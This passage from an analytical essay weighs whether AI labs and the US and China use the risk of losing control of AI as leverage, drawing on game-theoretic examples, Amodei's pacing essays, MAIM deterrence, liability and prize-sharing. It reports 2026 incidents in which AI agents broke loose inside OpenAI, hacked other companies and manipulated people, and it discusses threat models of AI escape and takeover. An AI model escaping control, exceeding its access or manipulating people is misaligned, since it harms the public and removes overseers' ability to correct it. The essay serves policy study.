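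OpenAI may have had other reasons for caution. News of the delay came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies faced new pressure over misuse of their models. The Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing. Even if OpenAI wanted to impress the president, the delay would still not be brinkmanship, because the company would be showing him its care rather than its willingness to run a risk.

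These delays also do not show that OpenAI had stopped accepting risk for speed. A company can delay its riskiest model and still develop the others faster than it would without competitors.

### Amodei's warnings and Anthropic's delay

Amodei's September essay is harder to classify, because it describes a shared danger in alarming terms and asks others to act. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

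He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access without waiting for anyone else. The other two proposals depend on rivals or governments.

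Anthropic went further in November by delaying the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the company pushed it back at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

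So Anthropic publicised a danger and attached a request, as a side using risk as a signal would. But it asked everyone to slow down, including itself, and began to hold back before anyone else had agreed. Its delay also doesn't depend on a concession. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely, which is a promise to respond to evidence about the technology, whatever rivals do.

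Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Whether or not Amodei is right, someone making a threat that leaves something to chance would have little reason to say that the risks can be made very small.

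The case for suspecting Anthropic of self-interest is stronger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A common speed limit could protect a leader from being overtaken, which might give Amodei a reason to exaggerate the danger. But exaggerating a danger is different from creating one, and any advantage to Anthropic would come from regulation rather than from a rival's fear of disaster.

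Amodei says Anthropic influences its rivals mainly by competing for staff. When a recruit joins because of a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic gains by looking careful, which is the reverse of what a brinkmanship model assumes.

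### How much the delay slows anything down

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will hardly slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates for this delay and for two versions of a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first.

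| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delay pretraining once, by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Wait 14 days, throughout the period of fastest progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

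The delay has so little effect in this model because Anthropic's other research continues. Two or three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect and stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are very uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies repeat the wait for successive AI models, so the table compares a single act with lasting policies.

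Both descriptions of the delay could be right. A company could lose customers or part of its lead in six weeks, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous systems arrive. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is a further sacrifice. But if the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic is still accepting most of the risk of continuing, and its reasons include competition. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

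Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Such a pause would signal restraint, and it would work by lowering the danger. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree about how much safety a country can achieve alone. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He thinks Amodei seems to expect that a slowdown at home might be enough.

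### A clause that looks like a threat

Some of OpenAI's written policy fits brinkmanship better than its conduct does. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival could take this as a threat that if it cut corners, OpenAI would too, putting everyone in more danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can pause and resume, a similar threat keeps both firms at a safe pace.

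The clause's details make it a poor threat. OpenAI said only that it "may" adjust its requirements, and it promised to check first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A rival has little to fear from a threat limited in this way. The clause makes more sense as a way to avoid losing business to a less careful competitor, which is risk accepted for speed. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change or disappear.

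By late 2026 OpenAI was proposing a different answer to the same problem. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and says that its own pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. It also published figures showing how well its models had predicted text over time, to help establish a common measure of progress. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass it.

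These figures make OpenAI's progress easier for rivals to see, but they don't display a danger. They would help rivals check whether everyone was keeping to an agreement.

### Vows to win and spending to discourage rivals

A public vow to race whatever others do can serve as a forfeit, one of Ellsberg's ways to make a threat believable. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". If he later agreed to hold back, opponents could quote the statement against him, so it raises L, the loss from giving way, and with it the risk he would run.

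But Trump's vow was a claim that the United States would win, not a threat of shared disaster. He didn't suggest that American AI might escape control and ruin China too, and he named nothing that China could do to make the United States stop. A government using AI danger as leverage would want its rival to worry that the project was unsafe. As a side effect, though, a vow to win can make it harder for a leader to back down later.

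Spending can also discourage a rival without any threat of disaster. Suppose winning the race to build advanced AI is worth 10 to a company, and entering costs 3. If the company has an even chance of winning, entering is worth 2 on average. If an established competitor spends so much that the company's chance falls to 20%, entering is worth −1, and the company should stay out. This calculation doesn't include the danger of AI, so the spending would deter the company just as well if AI were perfectly safe.

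A company that spends to discourage rivals is signalling strength rather than risk. It wants them to see its data centres, chips and staff, but it gains nothing from letting them see its safety failures, and it would accept a free safety improvement. It is harder to tell such spending from ordinary investment. Alibaba's planned investment in superintelligence might discourage smaller firms, but Alibaba could also want the computing power for its own customers. Spending would look more like a signal if it went well beyond what the company could use profitably even with no rivals watching.

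A show of strength may also fail to discourage a rival that has already paid its entry costs. Such a rival could respond to falling behind by taking fewer precautions, as the laggard does in one range of Roussel and colleagues' model. The show of strength would then unintentionally raise the risk of disaster.

### What Washington and Beijing do

Washington's conduct in 2026 mostly fits a government that accepts risk for speed, with some exceptions for dangers it takes seriously. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and to have access approved one customer at a time, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). A government trying to frighten China with a reckless AI industry would have had no reason to ask for this.

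The White House has also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises in his November essay. Reporting an accident shows a rival the danger, but the purpose is to help both sides deal with it. The United States has also allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Allowing the sales doesn't look like leverage either, unless the United States demanded something about AI development in return.

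Officials could still accept great danger to avoid losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a race could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The three compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that seemed to believe the slogan might have scared its opponent into giving way in a nuclear crisis, but in an AI race the same belief would make a government hurry whether or not its opponent knew about it.

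There is less evidence about Beijing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, partly because of its public statements and actions, and they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from policies that favour them over foreign competitors.

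Others take the rivalry more seriously. The political scientist Graham Allison calls AI the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei says the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

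These points show that China is a strong competitor and that the United States could lose its lead if it slowed down for long. They are weaker evidence about whether the Chinese government sees itself in a race to superintelligence, because Chinese companies would want better models for commercial reasons anyway. The government's public silence doesn't settle the question, since it could be racing in secret. But a secret race could not be brinkmanship, because Beijing would gain no leverage from a danger that Washington didn't know about. So there is better evidence that neither government is using the risk of losing control of AI as a threat than there is about whether China is racing.

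### Why a rival has to believe in the danger

Even a government that wanted to use AI danger as leverage would have trouble doing it. A rival gives way only if it thinks the danger is real, and people disagree far more about the dangers of AI than about what a nuclear war would do.

In 1962, American officials disagreed widely about the chance of war, but they had little doubt that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. With AI, people disagree about the outcome as well as the odds. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, only 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of such systems to dismiss them as science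 fiction.

Suppose two sides have the payoffs in Powell's starting case, so each will run a risk of up to about 18% to avoid giving way. One side starts a dangerous project to make the other give way. The table is based on the assumption that giving way would end the danger.

| The threatening side thinks the risk is | Its rival thinks the risk is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | The threat seems cheap to make, and the rival gives way |
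| 25% | 5% | The threat seems too dangerous to carry through, and the rival would ignore it |
| 5% | 5% | Neither gives way |
| 25% | 25% | Each would rather give way than run the whole risk, so the outcome depends on who expects the other to yield |

A side is in the best position to make a threat when it thinks the danger is small and its rival thinks it is large. In an AI race, that would favour the people who worry least about losing control. If both sides think the risk is 5% and it is really 25%, neither gives way and both run a 25% risk.

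AI risk is an even less effective threat when some of it would remain after a rival gave way. Suppose a rival values winning at 1, losing at −1 and disaster at −10. It is fully convinced that pressing on carries a 25% risk of disaster, but it thinks giving way would still leave a 20% risk. If it is sure to win unless disaster strikes, pressing on is worth −1.75 and giving way is worth −2.8, so it presses on. If giving way ended the danger, giving way would be worth −1 and the rival would yield.

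People's stated beliefs are also unreliable evidence in such a contest. A government facing a threat has reason to act unworried so its opponent thinks the threat has failed, while one that wants an agreement has reason to be open about its fears. A leader who dismisses AI danger in public could be sincere or bargaining. The government's actions at home are a better guide to what it believes. The request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 suggests that American officials took at least some security risks seriously, but it doesn't show that they believed AI could escape human control and ruin China too.

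The Hugging Face incident probably did more to change minds than any deliberate signal could have. Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down; the other is AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. OpenAI paused its frontier training, and the heads of rival companies backed Amodei's call to slow down. The incident seems to be an example of Schelling's observation that a danger can restrain people even when it is only a by-product.

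It also partly answers Tan's doubt that a limited AI disaster would slow a race. The incident may have changed people's estimates of how likely a disaster is, as well as how bad it would be. In his model, the probability of disaster, unlike its size, affects the decision to deploy first. If deployment costs 1 and the follower gets nothing, the value at which each state would rush to deploy rises from 1.25 to about 1.67 when the risk rises from 20% to 40%. That is a small change, and the companies' response was limited too. They delayed some work and called for rules, but Amodei still rejected a general pause.

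## Which nuclear-crisis advice can be used in an AI race

Advice for a nuclear crisis assumes that a leader creates danger on purpose, so some of it is useless to an AI developer that would prefer no danger. Dixit and colleagues end their study of the Cuban missile crisis with five rules for brinkmanship: start small and safe, raise the risk gradually, keep revising your estimate of the rival's payoffs, keep control of the risk, and be ready to de-escalate. An AI developer could follow parts of all five but would have to measure and control different things.

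### What the five rules would require

Kennedy started small by choosing a blockade, which was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once. An AI developer could start small by giving a new system few users and little freedom to act, but it has to know what the system can do to judge whether that step is small. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that worries about superintelligence, points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after training. Bilge's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached the top level of the company's scale for hacking ability.

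Raising the risk gradually gives a nuclear rival time to give way. Increasing capability in small steps would instead give an AI developer time to test each system before building the next. This works only if the danger also rises gradually, which it might not once AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that most projections have this process taking months to years to produce superintelligence. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that the process could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. To raise the risk gradually, a developer would have to limit both the size of each new model and how much of its research it hands over to AI.

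The third rule, revising your estimate of the rival, is harder to follow in an AI race because you learn so little from a rival's persistence. Suppose a government in a nuclear crisis thinks its rival is equally likely to be stubborn or soft. A stubborn rival never gives way, while a soft one would have had a 50% chance of giving way by now. If the rival is still holding on, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 50% to 67%. In an AI race, a company that would stop if everyone else did will usually keep building as long as the others do. If such a company would still be racing 90% of the time, seeing a rival race raises the chance that it is determined to race whatever others do from 50% to only 53%.

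A developer would learn more by finding out how careful and how far along its rival is, and whether the rival would accept a mutual halt. Some of this is hard to see from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because a better algorithm can make up for a shortage of all three. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a model built for much less than American companies were spending.

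Under the fourth rule, the risk must be high enough to make the rival comply but low enough for the threatening side to bear. If the rival's critical risk is 10% and the threatening side's is 18%, the risk should be between 10% and 18%. An AI developer gains nothing by keeping the danger above 10%, so it has no use for the lower limit. The upper limit still applies, but the developer controls only the part of the danger it creates, and it can't estimate the danger from past AI catastrophes because there is no record of any.

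Being ready to de-escalate is the most useful of the five rules for AI. Dixit and colleagues think Khrushchev realised almost too late that he was losing control of the crisis, and that American leaders may never have fully realised it. OpenAI's trouble in 2026 lasted for months. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a public account only at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the incident was much worse than the company had first implied. Most of these dates show when information was disclosed, so OpenAI may have understood the problem sooner than outsiders did.

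To follow this rule, a developer has to watch its own systems closely and decide in advance what would make it stop. It can halt a training run or switch off a model on its own computers, but it can't recall a system that has escaped or a model it has published for anyone to download. It also can't reverse a rival's project.

### Publicising the danger

In a nuclear crisis, publicising the danger can push a rival to give way. Some people hope it would also slow an AI race. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that both sceptics and China need to be "properly scared".

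Whether fear restrains a government depends on what it expects others to do if it waits. Suppose a technology costs 1 to deploy and is worth 10 if it causes no disaster, and the government thinks its own system has a 20% chance of causing one. If nobody else would deploy while it waits, deploying is worth 3 when the loss from disaster, D, is 20, and −3 when D is 50. A campaign that convinces the government that D is 50 rather than 20 therefore makes it stop. But if it expects its rival to deploy a system with a 25% risk, deploying first is better than waiting by 8 when D is 20 and by 9.5 when D is 50, so the same campaign makes it race harder.

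So a government has more reason to try to win the race if it hears that its rival is reckless, and less if it hears that its own developers can't control what they are building. Two prominent warnings in September 2026 came from people criticising their own side. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

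Warnings like these give Americans a reason to slow down, but they could have the opposite effect in Beijing. A Chinese official who reads that American companies are gambling with everyone's lives learns that American AI is dangerous, but may still trust China's. To scare China into restraint, as Smith wants, it would probably help more to show that Chinese models have the same problems, preferably through tests that Chinese researchers run themselves.

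### Showing resolve

A government that looks resolute in a nuclear crisis may persuade its rival to back down. In an AI race, looking resolute signals to the rival that if it holds back, the government will not do the same.

In the LessWrong model of a race, if there is a 20% risk of a disaster ten times as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. If the rival's vow to win lowers that estimate from 50% to 30%, a side that would have held back now races. Like any threat to race, the vow could make the other side hold back only if the race were a game of chicken.

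Resolve could do more good if it were directed at enforcing an agreement. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls the present race a "game of chicken" and proposes a public agreement to punish anyone who breaks a deal, with a penalty larger than their gain from breaking it. The penalty would have to be larger still if violators often escaped detection. With a gain of 10 and a 50% chance of detection, it would have to exceed 20.

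A violator that had built a superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. Manheim hopes the agreement would also show a future superintelligence how to remedy the violation that created it. That would help only if the system cared about what people had agreed. If developers could count on it to care, the race would be much less dangerous.

### Whether a warning shot would slow the race

A "warning shot" is a limited AI disaster that alerts people to the possibility of a much larger one. Some people expect such a "Chernobyl moment" to make governments cooperate and put safety first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that a warning shot would change little by itself, because a larger loss from the shared disaster (D) cancels out of each state's decision to deploy first.

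A warning shot could even speed up the race if each state trusts itself more than its rival, because the saviour premium grows with D. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner's finding that people who recognise a greater danger of extinction become more impatient and invest less in preventing it.

Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for unsafe systems. But people who expect a warning shot to help usually expect it to do so by changing laws and treaties. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether governments would act, a political question that Tan's algebra can't settle.

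The timing of a warning shot also matters. Abraham and colleagues found that restraint can be stable, but Tan thinks this is because they model a choice made before a race begins. If he is right, a warning shot could still help if it comes early or makes each side doubt that the other will continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful. In *Against racing to AGI*, they argue that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so states that came to understand the danger would have a strong reason to cooperate.

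An accident could also weaken a developer's trust in itself. If a developer puts its own risk at 15% and its rival's at 22%, its saviour premium is 3.5 when D is 50. An accident in its own laboratory might convince it that its risk is 22% too, and the premium would disappear. An accident in the rival's laboratory could increase the premium.

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far. Both leading American companies had one. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention an Anthropic incident, similar to OpenAI's, in which agents manipulated people. Both companies later delayed some of their work, but it is hard to say how much the incidents caused the delays. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) traces the alarm of that September largely to Coxon's resignation, and Amodei called for a slower pace only days after the resignation. Not every response was cautious. Bilge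 cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous.

The claim that warnings have no effect on companies would be hard to defend after 2026. The evidence that warnings affect governments, which are the players in Tan's model, is much weaker.

### Making the deployer pay or share

Tan's own remedies change what a state gains by deploying first. Suppose again that deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, D is 50 and the follower gets nothing. Each state rushes to deploy once the technology is worth 1.25, but the two together expect to gain only if it is worth at least 26.25. Tan looks for ways to raise the value at which states rush to deploy from 1.25 to 26.25.

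One is a liability that only the deployer pays. Because the rival doesn't pay it, it doesn't cancel. If the deployer owes an amount F when its system proves unsafe, it rushes to deploy at

W = (I + rF) / (1 − r)

Setting the liability F at 2D, or 100, gives (1 + 20)/0.8 = 26.25. F has to be twice D because each of the two states loses 50 in a disaster.

The other remedy is to give the follower a share S of the prize, so that coming second is less terrible. By Tan's formula for the preemption threshold, the states rush to deploy at 26.25 when S is 10/21, or about 0.48. The next table shows the effects of smaller measures and of the two remedies combined.

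| Liability if the system is unsafe | Follower's share | States rush to deploy at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0% | 13.75 |
| 100 | 0% | 26.25 |
| 0 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 40% | 6.25 |
| 0 | 47.6% | 26.25 |
| 50 | 23.8% | 26.25 |

Half the liability has about half the effect. Sharing has very little effect until the split is nearly equal, so a modest promise to share would hardly slow a race unless it came with a liability.

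By Tan's original definition, the suicide region is the range in which a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. A liability of 2D moves this region, though Tan writes that it eliminates it. The deployer now risks the liability on top of its own loss of 50, so it expects to lose unless the technology is worth 38.75, yet it still rushes at 26.25. The liability stops states from deploying when the two together would expect to lose. A share of 10/21 does this too, and also eliminates the region.

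The liability is difficult to collect because nobody would be left to pay or receive it after a truly global disaster. Tan therefore wants the developer to deposit the money with an independent custodian beforehand, and to forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. His formula, by contrast, charges the developer only if the system is unsafe. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 20 would be enough instead of 100.

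The scheme would then depend mostly on the certificate, and somebody would have to be able to tell whether a superintelligent system was safe. Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work best for severe but survivable disasters, and that even a small deposit would help. He also concedes that a state might willingly forfeit its deposit to dominate the world. It is hard to see who could make the United States or China pay a deposit at all.

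Prize-sharing requires the loser to trust the winner. If superintelligence gave its owner complete dominance, as Tan assumes, nobody could make the owner keep its promise to share. Companies under one government could sign a contract to share profits, but rival states would have to share military power as well. The right share also depends on D, which nobody knows. A third is enough if D is 5, but the share must be 49.8% if D is 500. Tan would rather set the share too high, because he thinks deploying too late does much less harm than deploying too early.

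### Why verification may calm a race and then speed it up

Inspections could slow a race by showing the leader that it has time. In the same example, a state that knows its rival is years from deployment can wait until the technology is worth 13.75, when it expects to gain by deploying, instead of rushing to deploy at 1.25.

Tan expects the calm to end when the leader is nearly ready, because the laggard will know that too. Suppose the technology is now worth 14. If the laggard lets the leader deploy, it gets none of the prize and still faces a 20% risk of disaster, for an expected value of −10. If it can rush out its own system with a 35% risk, its expected value is −9.4, so it rushes and everyone's risk rises from 20% to 35%.

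Sharing the prize could prevent this sprint. If the follower got 48% of the prize, the laggard could expect about −4.6 from waiting and about −13.8 from rushing. Tan therefore wants inspections combined with prize-sharing. The laggard can also sprint only if it has something to deploy, so inspections are safer when one side is far ahead than when the two are close. Race models in which teams know each other's capabilities show a similar pattern.

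Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that many forms of verification could reveal sensitive information, which a laggard could use to catch up. They add that an agreement would need very strong enforcement, for which there are few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Brinkmanship may describe one part of the AI contest well. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to disable any rival project that sought dominance. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write that the United States must make clear that such a project would provoke retaliation. A rival could see this threat, would know what to stop doing, and could expect the threatening state to relent once the project stopped.

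The proposal resembles brinkmanship even in how it treats protection. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence depends on each side's project staying visible and vulnerable. In an ordinary race, a contestant would accept free protection for its data centres.

The threat differs from Schelling's in that a government may be willing to disable a rival's project, whereas no sane government wants a nuclear war. But neither side would fully control whether the resulting conflict grew into a war.

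That risk of war may have to provide most of the deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival disable it. Suppose W and L are both 1, a war is worth −10, and a project has a 40% chance of surviving. With no risk of war, continuing is worth −0.2 and halting is worth −1, so the state continues. By the formula for a challenger that may still lose the fight, it halts only if continuing carries more than about an 8% risk of war.

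Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if a rival continued, because it would slow the rival down and push it toward less dangerous methods. They also think a race for superintelligence would invite attacks anyway, so it is better to agree beforehand on limits and a ladder of escalating responses. This ladder follows the advice to start small and raise the risk gradually.

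The ladder works only if a state knows which activities would provoke a response. MIRI doubts that anyone can draw a clear line, because AI takes over research little by little and a state could edge across without obviously breaking the rule. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate ambiguity. The United States hasn't said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. But an attack that shuts down a country's power grid is unmistakable, whereas a state could cross a line in AI research without realising it, because the research advances every month.

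Mistakes could also start a conflict. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude it is close to superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. If each side fears the other is about to act on such a mistake, each has a reason to act first.

Other critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat would be effective for long. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney find it less reliable than nuclear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to make large data centres less necessary, so deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. They think the delay could be valuable, but they can't tell whether it would be worth the risk of nuclear escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid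 Extinction* (2025) notes that historical examples of sabotage mostly come from wartime, and leaves open what the steps of escalation would be.

Some RAND researchers would rather make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience. If a country could withstand a rival winning the race, its L would be smaller. In Powell's starting case, lowering L from 1 to 0 halves the risk of disaster a side will accept, from 18% to 9%, without requiring any threats.
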